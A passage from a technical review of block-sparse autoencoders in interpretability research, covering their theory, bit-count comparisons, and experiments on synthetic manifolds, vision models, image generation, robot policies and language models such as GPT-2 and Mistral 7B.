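The group lasso norm is the same whether one block contains a whole feature or several blocks divide it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's objective favours the single block in a simple setting. The activations contain one feature and are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius *t* in a *d*-dimensional subspace, where *d* is at least 2. Each block has at least *d* latents, only one block may be active at a time, and λ is between 0 and t²/d. Any weights that minimise the average loss then send almost every activation to the same block, and that block's contributions span exactly the feature's subspace.

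The proof relies on the nuclear norm's dependence on the weights. A block that handles only part of the sphere still receives activations that vary in all *d* directions, and it incurs a penalty for each direction it transmits, however rarely it is active. If two blocks split the feature, both have to transmit the same directions.

For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, the best single block multiplies every activation by 0.9. The error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a loss of 0.19. If one block instead handles the points closer to the horizontal axis and another handles the rest, the lowest possible loss is 0.33.

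The theorem considers only one feature, so it does not establish that SASA recovers features from real activations, which contain several at once. With several features, blocks can interfere with each other's selection, as block 3 did in the example, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave this case open. Unrelated features can also share a block, which cannot happen when there is only one feature. The theorem also does not show that gradient descent will reach the minimum.

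The vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers have no nuclear norm, so they lack even this guarantee. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found that Grassmannian blocks sometimes split a feature between them in synthetic data with four active features.

### Why reconstruction cannot determine the block size

For a fixed number of active blocks, larger blocks reconstruct activations better, as expected, since a larger block can match a smaller one by leaving some latents unused. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction also improved steadily when they increased the number of blocks or let more of them be active. If reconstruction were the only criterion, we would always choose the largest feasible block.

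The result reverses if we fix the number of active latents instead. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 with 12,288 latents, 120 of them active. They scored how well GPT-2 predicted text from the reconstructions, with 100 percent meaning as well as with the original activations and 0 percent meaning as well as with zeros in their place. The score was 99.0 percent with blocks of two and 98.4 percent with blocks of eight. Larger blocks restrict which latents can be active together, so the smallest blocks reconstruct best.

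Fel and colleagues therefore first asked how accurate a reconstruction needs to be. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, more and more coarsely and measured the effect on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. They then compared how many bits each featurizer needs to describe an activation this accurately.

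### Counting the bits

This comparison applies the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. For an allowed error δ, the length has four terms:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

- The support term is the number of bits needed to specify which *k* of the *G* blocks are active.
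- The code term covers the values inside the active blocks.
- The residual term covers $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the blocks missed.
- The dictionary term is the cost of describing the atoms, divided by the number *N* of activations that use them.

Fel and colleagues estimate the code and residual terms from the variance in each direction. A direction with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, so a variance of 3δ takes one bit and 15δ takes two. In the code term, they multiply the bits for each direction by how often the block is active.

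Block sparsity saves bits in the support term because one label identifies all *b* latents in a block. With eight blocks of two latents and two blocks active, there are 28 possible supports, compared with 1,820 for an ordinary code with 16 latents and four active.

| Blocks *G* | Latents per block *b* | Active blocks *k* | log₂ C(*G*, *k*) | log₂ C(*Gb*, *kb*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 bits | 10.8 bits |
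| 4,096 | 3 | 16 | 148 bits | 449 bits |

The formula assumes that all supports of the same size are equally likely. If some latents of an ordinary autoencoder nearly always fire together, a coding scheme that exploits this could use fewer bits. The saving therefore depends partly on the coding scheme.

### Results on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained 96 versions of each featurizer, with block sizes from 1 to 32, on the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv3 ViT-B's final layer. With an allowed error of 20 percent of the variance, the Grassmannian featurizer had its shortest descriptions at block sizes of 2 to 4, and the best size decreased somewhat as the number of blocks grew.

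For the vanilla featurizer, the best block size was 1 to 3. Fel and colleagues suggest this is because a free decoder can already spread a feature's structure over several atoms. In some settings the best size was 1, so blocks offered no advantage. The group lasso featurizer could handle the largest blocks but left more bits in the residual. The minima were shallow and the grid of sizes was coarse, so Fel and colleagues trust the overall preference for moderate blocks more than any particular size.

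Fel and colleagues varied the block size while holding *G* and *k* constant, which keeps the support term constant for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers. These results therefore do not come from the saving in the table above. The best block size balances a smaller residual against a larger code and dictionary. In each comparison, the one-dimensional autoencoder had fewer latents, both total and active, than the block-sparse ones. Comparing autoencoders with equal numbers of latents would be a stricter test of whether grouping latents helps.

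### How many dimensions does a block use?

A block may have more dimensions than its feature needs. To measure how many it uses, Fel and colleagues computed the stable rank of its codes, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if the codes vary in a single direction and *b* if they vary equally across all *b* dimensions of the block. On DINOv3, the average levelled off near 3 even for blocks of 16. From this and the bit counts, they conclude that the model's features are roughly three-dimensional on average.

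However, the stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. They also computed the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares and is more sensitive to these directions. Two blocks of 16 can have the same stable rank but very different effective ranks:

| Variances in the 16 directions | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 1, thirteen of 0 | 3 | 3 |
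| One of 1, fifteen of 0.133 | 3 | 11.5 |

For the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers, the effective rank at *b* = 16 was roughly 60 to 66 percent of the maximum, or about ten dimensions. Most of their blocks therefore probably resemble the second row more than the first, with a few strong directions and many weaker ones. For the group lasso featurizer, it was about 17 percent, or fewer than three dimensions. Neither measure shows whether the directions in a block belong to one feature or to several unrelated ones.

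Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes to suit features of different dimensions, but none of their approaches worked on synthetic data. They used 128 blocks of one latent, 38 of two and 90 of three. The larger blocks tended to have larger norms, so TopK selected them over smaller ones and they absorbed one-dimensional features. Dividing each norm by √*b* favoured blocks of one instead. Subtracting an amount proportional to *b* also failed, as did replacing TopK with JumpReLU and an L0 penalty.

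An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks. But features settled into blocks early in training, and gradient descent left them there because moving them would have raised the loss for a long time. For DINOv3 and the image-text model CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram returned to equal-sized blocks and chose a size of 3 after trying many configurations.

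### Reading strength and position

A block's norm shows how strongly its feature is present. For a vision model, we can draw the norm at each patch as a heat map to see where in the image the feature occurs. If the block's atoms are not perpendicular, the length of the contribution $D_g z_g$ is a safer measure, and Dalili and Mahdavi use it when they test explanations of SASA's blocks.

The position of the contribution within the subspace shows which value the feature has. Because the individual latents depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, Fel and colleagues read the position from the contributions themselves:

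1. They collect a block's contributions from all the inputs on which it is active.
2. They find the principal components of these contributions.
3. They describe each input by its coordinates along these components.

For images, researchers colour each patch by converting its first three coordinates in the subspace into amounts of red, green and blue. Patches with similar colours lie close together in the subspace. To find out what a region represents, researchers look at the patches that fall there or generate images whose activations match points along a path through it.

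Strength and position are not always separate. If a feature's values fill a disc around the origin, those near the centre have small norms, so the block may not be selected even when the feature is present. If we don't subtract the average contribution before computing principal components, the first component may mostly reflect the feature's strength. For an evenly filled circle, the two components have equal variance, so their directions are arbitrary and only the angle around the circle is meaningful.

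Principal components are ordered by how much variance they explain, and they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Dalili and Mahdavi note that finding a feature's subspace does not automatically provide interpretable coordinates within it, and they often rely on inspecting the results by hand to interpret them.

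## What do block-sparse autoencoders recover in synthetic data and vision models?

The clearest evidence comes from synthetic data, because researchers must know the features in advance to test directly whether a block recovers one. On synthetic data, block-sparse autoencoders recover multi-dimensional features much better than ordinary sparse autoencoders do, although they sometimes split one feature between two blocks. For vision models, the evidence combines measurements over many blocks with close studies of a few hand-picked ones.

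### Known manifolds, four at a time

Fel and colleagues placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were shapes such as circles, discs, spheres, tori and helices. They gave every shape the same average size and a random orientation. Each of the 300,000 training activations was the sum of four randomly chosen features, without noise. The features' individual dimensions add up to roughly 240, so the features have to overlap in this space.

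To score an autoencoder, they matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. They then took held-out activations that contained the feature and compared its true contribution $m$ with the contribution $\hat{m}$ of that block alone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m^{(j)} - \hat{m}^{(j)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m^{(j)} - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the feature's average contribution. A block that reproduced only one of a circle's two coordinates would score 0.5, even if another block supplied the other coordinate. For the ordinary autoencoder, the score uses as many of the best-fitting latents as the feature has dimensions.

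| Method | Average R² per feature |
|---|---|
| Oracle that knows which subspaces are active | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |

Two other designs with multi-dimensional units, SMixAE and a mixture of factor analysers, scored 0.71 and 0.38.

The test suits block-sparse methods because the data are sums of a few low-dimensional features, as the methods assume. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best setting. For the vanilla featurizer, this was 256 blocks of four latents, with four blocks active. Each activation also contained four features, a number that nobody knows in a real network.

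### The Manifold Zoo

Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a separate test on very similar data, which they call the Manifold Zoo. It also has 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight and half curved, with four in each activation. Of the block-sparse autoencoders, they trained only the Grassmannian featurizer, with 256 blocks of three latents and four active blocks. They compared it with an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had the same number of parameters and 12 active latents.

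They also tried to repair the ordinary autoencoder by using firing statistics to group its latents after training. In a second dataset, they made some features more likely to occur together.

| Method | R², independent features | R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
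| Grassmannian featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When features were independent, grouping the ordinary autoencoder's latents after training closed about 70 percent of the gap between it and the block-sparse autoencoder. The latents evidently contained much of the missing structure, but it was split among them. Grouping worked less well when features were correlated, because latents for different features may then fire together, just as latents for a single feature do.

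Although a group penalty can favour putting features that occur together in the same block, the blocks' score did not fall. Jerpelea and Ananthram did find merged blocks, which held as many as three one-dimensional features.

The score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not explain the difference, but they did not tune the settings in the same way, and they left the learned scale γ out of their featurizer. The choice of variant may also matter, since Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, preferred the vanilla featurizer to the Grassmannian one partly because it recovered synthetic features better. Blocks still scored well above single latents in both Fel and colleagues' test and Jerpelea and Ananthram's.

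### Why a feature splits between two blocks

The average of 0.77 combines sharply different results for different features. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Each feature needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight, and they counted more than eight as a failure. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always needed one block. Other shapes varied from run to run, but every feature fitted into one block in at least one run. A single block can therefore represent any of these features, and whether training splits a feature across blocks depends on the starting weights.

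Features still split across blocks whether the autoencoder had 128, 256 or 512 blocks. Raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made the splitting worse, and no feature then fit into a single block. With four features and eight active blocks, an autoencoder can use two blocks for every feature.

Unlike latents that tile a manifold, the two blocks of a split feature cover different dimensions of that feature, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Suppose one block covers the first two axes of a three-dimensional feature and another covers the third. At the point (0.6, 0, 0.8), the first block alone leaves a squared error of 0.64, and the second alone leaves 0.36. Using both leaves no error but takes up two of the four blocks allowed to be active.

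Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature around the third pass through the data. The overlap between their subspaces rose to about twice that of random pairs, then fell.

Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand the process, but they tentatively suggest that blocks first learn the directions in which a feature varies most, so two blocks can start learning the same feature. Each block then receives gradients only from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once the two blocks cover different variation, removing either would increase the error, so gradient descent keeps both. They found that neither the auxiliary loss nor the gradual lowering of *k* during training contributed much.

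### Tournament Top-K

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the autoencoder selects blocks. For each activation, it goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest:

1. It compares the next block with those it has already accepted, using a measure of how much the directions they actually use overlap.
2. If the overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, it skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one. Otherwise it accepts the new block.
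3. It stops when it has accepted *k* blocks.

For example, suppose *k* = 2, three blocks have norms of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, and the first two overlap by 0.3. Ordinary selection keeps the first two, while Tournament Top-K keeps the first and third.

If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the block with more wins is preferred in all their later contests, even when its norm is smaller. Many pairs overlap early in training and later settle on different features, so a single threshold would not work. Only about a third of the pairs with overlap above 0.1 are true splits. The contests begin after about 16 passes through the data, when the blocks have had time to specialise.

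The rule merges a split feature into one block because it stops the two blocks that share the feature from firing on the same input. Only the block with the larger norm fires, and it must reconstruct the whole feature by itself. Each block sometimes has the larger norm, so both learn the whole feature. Their overlap then passes 0.5, and one block permanently replaces the other. Blocks for different features tend to drift apart and stop competing.

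On the correlated dataset, this raised the featurizer's share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (It is a coincidence that the average R² in the table is also 0.77.) Jerpelea and Ananthram report no test of the rule on a real network, where it might also suppress blocks for distinct features whose subspaces overlap.

The rule does not prevent unrelated features from merging in a block that is larger than they need. Jerpelea and Ananthram hoped mixed block sizes would solve that problem, but features settled into blocks of the wrong size. They suggest that a similar intervention in block selection might help.

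### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier, allows a partial check on a real network because researchers had already studied how it represents curves. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Liv Gorton later found sparse autoencoder latents that filled most of the gaps between those orientations. Both sets of detectors are spread around the full circle of orientations.

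Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block, with 16 dimensions, that was active for curves of every orientation. They varied the orientation θ of a synthetic curve through 360 degrees and split the block's contribution into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

The vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ span a plane in which the contribution completes ω loops as the curve rotates through 360 degrees. The first mode distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third every 120 degrees.

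Any periodic response can be written as a sum of such modes, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could explain the higher ones. They kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block.

| Share of variance | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
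| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Block's contribution, first mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The higher modes therefore come from the network. Fel and colleagues also propose that some known curve neurons, which respond equally to opposite orientations, read the second mode. The noise test does not establish this, because neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would also produce several modes, since a single sine wave cannot form a narrow peak. The percentages are careful measurements of one selected block, so they show that a block can hold a manifold that single latents tile, but not how often this happens.

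### Classes and maps in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues compared blocks with single latents across whole dictionaries for DINOv3. In one test, they searched for the block that best detects each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used labelled images to fit a direction inside each block, scored each image by the largest value along that direction across its 196 patches, and chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. Blocks had higher F1 scores than single latents at every number of active units, and the advantage grew with block size.

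Part of this advantage may come from fitting to the labels, which can select any direction in the three-dimensional subspace of a three-latent block, whereas a single latent has only one direction. Better class detection therefore does not necessarily mean that the block as a whole represents the class.

In a related test, linear classifiers trained on the entire code recognised ImageNet classes more accurately than those trained on the raw activations, but they were no better at segmentation or depth estimation.

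Fel and colleagues also measured how smoothly a feature's strength changes across an image. They took the eight strongest features in each image, scaled their maps to the same overall size, and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With 64 active units, maps from blocks of four were about five times smoother than maps from single latents. This fits the idea that blocks follow continuous properties of a scene. But the norm of several latents can be smoother than any one of them, as with the two stripe filters earlier. A comparison with randomly grouped latents would help show how much of the effect comes from learned structure.

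### Blocks that follow light and shadow

The best evidence that a DINOv3 block represents a specific physical quantity comes from computer-generated scenes. Fel and colleagues rendered 12 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks by how closely each block's contribution followed the lighting across all 12 models.

One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for every model, so they do not depend on one kind of object. The norm of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness at every sun height tested.

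This is stronger evidence than a selection of similar-looking patches because the renderer provides the true brightness. However, Fel and colleagues searched the whole dictionary for blocks that matched the lighting, and they plot the match as curves without giving a summary score. They also don't report a corresponding result for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A block's norm is a single number, so one latent might follow brightness just as well. The argument for a multi-dimensional block depends on the positions inside it, which they show as coloured overlays on the images.

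Several of the other DINOv3 findings are selected examples. One block contains image patches of cabbage in one region and cauliflower in another, and images generated to match points between the two regions change gradually from leaves to florets. Such examples help explain what positions in a block may mean, but they don't show how many blocks are equally easy to interpret.

### How coherent are the blocks on average?

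Chang and Krutsylo ran a broader test, training vanilla featurizers with 75 blocks on DINOv3 activations and examining every block. For each block, they collected six images with strong responses and formed three fixed pairs. They used the language model GPT-6.1 Sol to judge, without being told which method had produced the images, whether the marked regions in each pair shared a specific meaning such as an object, part or material. They took the majority of three separate judgements.

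On average, 59.9 percent of the pairs shared a specific meaning. Larger featurizers may do better, since 75 blocks have to cover everything in a varied collection of photographs. Chang and Krutsylo did not include an ordinary sparse autoencoder in this comparison, so the result measures how coherent the blocks are but not whether they are better than single latents.

The GGF method uses labelled outlines of objects to improve the blocks. It starts some blocks from the main directions of variation in each object category's patches. During training, it rewards a chosen block for responding at the object's location and for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings. With GGF, the share of coherent pairs rose to 93.4 percent.

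In a larger comparison with 4,096 blocks, they measured how much of the difference between object and background a single block could reconstruct:

| | Vanilla | GGF |
|---|---|---|
| Object–background difference in one block | 21.4% | 42.8% |
| Variance of activations explained | 80.4% | 76.9% |

The vanilla figure fits the splitting seen in synthetic data, since most of what distinguishes an object lay outside the best single block. But the network may not represent an object as a single feature, so some of this spread may be correct. Jerpelea and Ananthram, who removed blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP activations, also report that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect, but they give no figures.

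GGF partly changes the method's aim, because labels now help determine what a block should contain. Some of the benefit extended to categories whose labels Chang and Krutsylo withheld during training. At a false-positive rate of about 5 percent, the best single block detected 66.1 percent of images containing a withheld category, compared with 57.2 percent for the vanilla featurizer.

### Steering image generation

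If a network uses the positions in a block, changing the position should change the output in a corresponding way. Fel and colleagues tested this with SDXL, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. They trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 latents and found one block active for pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a pretzel and, for four steps, held the block at a value it had taken on real activations. Different values produced different kinds of pretzel.

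For hats, men and coffee, a flexible grid was fitted to the observed values in the relevant block, and an image was generated at each grid point. Nearby points tended to give similar images, but the grid's axes had no obvious meaning.

These results are all selected examples. Fel and colleagues argue that staying within the dense regions of a block keeps the images realistic, whereas moving in an arbitrary direction may not. They report no measurements of realism or control and no comparison with steering by single latents.

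### Robot foundation models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests steering in a more demanding setting. It applies vanilla block-sparse featurizers to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, an instruction and the robot's state into movements. Previous sparse autoencoders for such models had mostly used small datasets or averaged the activations of many tokens. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained both block-sparse and ordinary autoencoders on about 52 million separate token activations. Both kept 63 latents active, which the block-sparse version selected as 21 blocks of three.

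In the main steering test, the model MolmoAct2 received an instruction to pick up one of two objects. The researchers looked for a small set of blocks or latents that would redirect its predicted movement towards the other object. As a reference, they used activation patching, which replaces the original activations with those from a run that targets the other object. If Δ is the change in the predicted end point of the movement, the recovery score is

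$$R = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{steer} \cdot \Delta_{patch}}{\|\Delta_{patch}\|^2}$$

A score of 100 percent means that steering moved the end point as far as patching did in the same direction. The averages over 52 held-out comparisons were:

| What the researchers edited | Blocks used (latents) | Recovery, blocks | SAE latents used | Recovery, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object, layer 3 | 2.2 (6.5) | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
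| View of the table, layer 7 | 20.4 (61.2) | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Position of the target, layer 23 | 1 (3) | 99.7% | 1 | 98.2% |

The two methods perform about equally well when editing the object's name or position, but the ordinary autoencoder is clearly better when editing the image. The block-sparse method needs the same number of units or fewer, but each block has three latents, so it edits more latents in every row. Two other comparisons in the paper need the same caution because they also compare a block of several latents with a single latent. Removing one block had a larger effect than removing one latent, and one block predicted robot variables such as gripper state better than one latent did.

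Blocks did better than single latents when the researchers edited the object's name throughout an entire task on a real robot. Over 60 trials, the robot placed the substituted object in the basket 93.3 percent of the time with blocks and 75 percent with single latents. These trials used only three pairs of objects, and each method had one fixed set of edits for each direction of substitution. For swaps between a mouse and a towel, the success rates were 90 and 65 percent, so this pair accounts for a good part of the difference.

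The researchers also used a block from the robot model π0.5 to change its training data. The block fired on 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and on none of 25 successful grasps. They used it to find similar moments in a large collection of demonstrations, and excluded the corresponding actions, about 1.4 percent of the total, from the training loss. They then closed the retrained robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp an object, and timed how long it took to reopen.

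The paper's text reports that this delay increased from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials per method, while its table reports an increase from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15. Both increases are large. Four other ways of choosing the same amount of data produced average delays of at most 5.74 seconds in the table, and the robot still completed all 20 ordinary tasks. None of those alternatives used a latent from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the experiment shows that the block is useful but not that the block structure was necessary. The researchers conclude that block-sparse featurizers are not always better, and that the larger and unpooled training data also mattered.

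## Do group penalties work on language models?

Two attempts to train group-sparse autoencoders on language models led to different conclusions. The first offered little that an ordinary sparse autoencoder could not, while SASA reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat worse. But the researchers measured different things, and in both attempts the months of the year remained spread over several groups.

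### The Group SAE

Joshua Engels and his colleagues found circular features for weekdays and months by clustering an autoencoder's latents after training. Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann then tried to build an autoencoder that would find such features directly, and Engels describes the outcome in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*. Their Group SAE replaced the L1 norm of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with the group lasso norm, using groups of two latents.

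The first experiment used synthetic data made of 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. Each circle had a 1 in 100 chance of being present, so each activation was the sum of random points on an average of 16 circles. Engels estimated that an ordinary autoencoder needs four atoms per circle because its latents cannot be negative. Ordinary autoencoders with 12,800 and 25,600 latents found the right planes but explained only about half of the variance. The larger one used about twice as many atoms per circle as the smaller one, which is feature splitting, whereas a successful Group SAE would have used only four per circle.

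The two atoms in each group learned to lie in the plane of the same circle, but at first they pointed in the same direction. Such duplicates reduce the penalty because splitting a value of 1 equally between two identical atoms lowers the group norm from 1 to 0.71. Engels then penalized positive dot products between the two atoms, which made them perpendicular.

The other problem was that several groups shared each circle, and the researchers never really solved it. Part of the cause may be that the latents are nonnegative, which confines a group of two to a quarter of its plane, although Engels does not suggest this. Suppose one group has atoms pointing right and up and another has atoms pointing left and down. A point halfway between up and left needs 0.71 of an atom from each group, for a total norm of 1.41. Adding a third group with atoms pointing up and left lowers the norm to 1. The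 penalty therefore favours four groups per circle, one for each quarter.

### Weekdays and months in GPT-2

On GPT-2's layer 7 activations, the Group SAE explained slightly more variance than an ordinary ReLU autoencoder at the same sparsity. In many groups, the two latents fired on largely the same tokens. Engels found some of the groups' planes somewhat interpretable, but none had a very interesting shape. He thought clustering an ordinary autoencoder's latents might have found the same examples.

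He then checked the circle of months, which was already known to exist in this layer. He collected sentences ending in the name of a month, picked the 25 latents most active on them, and rebuilt the activations from those latents alone. The months formed a circle in the reconstructions from both autoencoders. The ordinary latents mostly fired for a single month, while many of the Group SAE's latents fired for several neighbouring months, as expected if they were learning the plane instead of individual values. About half of the Group SAE's 25 latents shared a group with another of the 25, which would almost never happen by chance among thousands of groups.

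These are signs of the intended structure, but the Group SAE still needed many latents for both the month plane and the weekday plane. The researchers also tried gated groups and groups with TopK selection. Neither explained more variance than the ordinary autoencoder, and TopK seemed to work especially badly, though they did not investigate either much further.

### Why training could not repair the groups

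Dividing latents into groups arbitrarily is harmless only if training can bring related latents together. Engels tested this by training a Group SAE on synthetic data, shuffling its latents among the groups, and resuming training. The autoencoder could not move the latents into the correct groups.

Grouping the right latents together would have lowered the loss, but no series of gradual changes led to that grouping. To move a feature into another group, training has to turn an existing atom towards a new direction, and the atom may not reconstruct anything well while it turns. Jerpelea and Ananthram later ran into a similar problem when features settled early into blocks of the wrong size. Engels suspected that autoencoders find the right groups from a random start only when the data are as simple as his circles.

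Fixed groups have other drawbacks. Most features may need no group, some may need more than two dimensions, and one latent may belong to several groups. The researchers therefore considered learning the groups. The simplest idea, which they never tried, was to regularly reassign latents according to how often they fire together. Brinkmann treated any consecutive active latents as a group, but Engels recalls that this was not particularly promising.

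Engels gave each item a position in two-dimensional space, where items attracted each other if they occurred together and repelled each other otherwise. This recovered the correct pairs when different pairs never occurred together. When each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, the pairs still formed, but chance co-occurrences pulled all the points into a ring. He tested this only on a table of positions, without an autoencoder.

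### Engels's reasons for doubt

After about three months, Engels doubted the whole approach because a network may contain many more manifolds than concepts. At GPT-2's first step, for example, each token has one fixed activation, so an autoencoder with one latent per token and K = 1 can reconstruct every activation perfectly. But the tokens may form far more circles and other shapes than there are tokens, since a token can belong to several. A dictionary with one group per shape would be very large. He thought it might be necessary to study how the network computes with its activations instead.

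He was also unsure how to measure success. A group of related latents may represent one multi-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that often occur together, and there are only a few known circular features to check against. Matryoshka autoencoders and clustering were also strong alternatives. He would recommend the direction only to someone with an intuition for where a good idea might lie.

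### SASA on a matched budget

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary designs, using layer 7 of GPT-2 again. Every autoencoder had 24,576 atoms, trained on 300 million tokens and had about 120 active latents. SASA arranged its latents in blocks of six. The results below are averages over three training runs:

| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction from reconstructions | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
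| First letters, full absorption | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| First letters, mean absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Concept families, mean absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Full absorption counts only cases where all the main latents are inactive, while mean absorption also counts cases where they activate too weakly. The ten concept families include weekdays, countries, colours and animals.

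SASA's reconstructions were worse than BatchTopK's, falling short of perfect text prediction by 1.3 percent compared with 0.3 percent. SASA also had the lowest interpretability score. In that test, a language model describes a latent or block from examples, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent or block. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block may be harder to describe because it combines several related values.

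The reduction in absorption is less uniform than the table suggests. Across three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, SASA had the lowest full absorption of first letters in eight of nine settings, but the lowest mean absorption in only four. Part of the difference may arise because latents in an active block are almost never exactly zero, so complete inactivity is rarer than in an ordinary code even if a letter's direction is just as scattered. The comparison was also not fully matched, because the ordinary autoencoders trained without the input normalisation and gradual increase in learning rate that SASA used.

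For concept families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine settings. However, this test treats a whole block as one unit and compares it with single latents. A unit with six atoms has more room to represent every member of a family, so we would expect part of SASA's advantage from unit size alone.

### Can a block identify the member?

Another test gave both kinds of autoencoder the same number of atoms. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi chose either the block that best detected it or up to six ordinary latents, then trained a linear classifier to predict the member, such as which weekday the text mentioned. The classifier was 86.2 percent accurate with SASA and 68.9 percent accurate with BatchTopK, the best alternative. With up to 24 atoms, the accuracies were 94.8 and 86.7 percent.

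The selection rule favours blocks, though, because a latent or block qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. This normally excludes a latent that fires only on "Monday", even though seven such latents, one for each day, would identify the weekday perfectly. The result is good evidence that a block which detects a family also distinguishes its members, but it does not show that an ordinary autoencoder has lost the distinction.

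### Steering Mistral 7B

If a block represents months, removing it should make the network less likely to name a month. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this in Mistral 7B with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first mention of the day or month, they removed the part of the activation in the selected block's subspace. To test the opposite effect, they replaced that word with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added twice the block's average contribution for months or weekdays.

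They then measured the total probability of all month names, or of all weekday names, as the next word:

| What they removed or added | Months, removed | Months, added | Weekdays, removed | Weekdays, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 5.6% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Selected block | 40.9% | 78.7% | 45.2% | 80.1% |
| Next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 7.2% | 88.1% | 11.3% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 7.2% | 88.9% | 8.7% |
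| Random subspace or direction | 86.1% | 5.9% | 90.0% | 5.9% |

Within each concept, all the added vectors had the same length, so the size of the change cannot explain the effect. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also changed almost nothing. In sentences written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of a month name from 0.6 to 56.8 percent.

These controls are convincing evidence that the selected blocks affect the network's predictions. But the table omits ordinary SAE latents, so we cannot tell whether a block steers better than one or a few of them. The experiment also does not test whether moving within the block changes one month into another, because the added vector has a single fixed direction and the measure counts any month as a success. With the block removed, the network still gave month names a probability of about 41 percent,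 so it could get much of the information elsewhere.

SASA spreads the months in Mistral across several blocks instead of capturing them in a single circle. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 month-specific latents in an ordinary autoencoder and, using the same rule, eight month-specific blocks in SASA. Two of these blocks accounted for 67 percent of the eight blocks' activity, and in the more active of the two, the months lay in order around a complete ring. Eight blocks are far fewer to inspect than 77 latents, but each block contains eight latents, which makes 64 in total. SASA's dictionary was also only half the size of the autoencoder's.

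### Which differences explain the outcome?

The two designs differ in several respects at once:

| | Group SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per group | 2 | 6 for GPT-2, 8 for Mistral 7B |
| Values | Nonnegative | Positive or negative |
| Selection | Group lasso penalty | Fixed number of groups (an average for Mistral) |
| Extra penalty within a group | On atoms with similar directions | On the nuclear norm |
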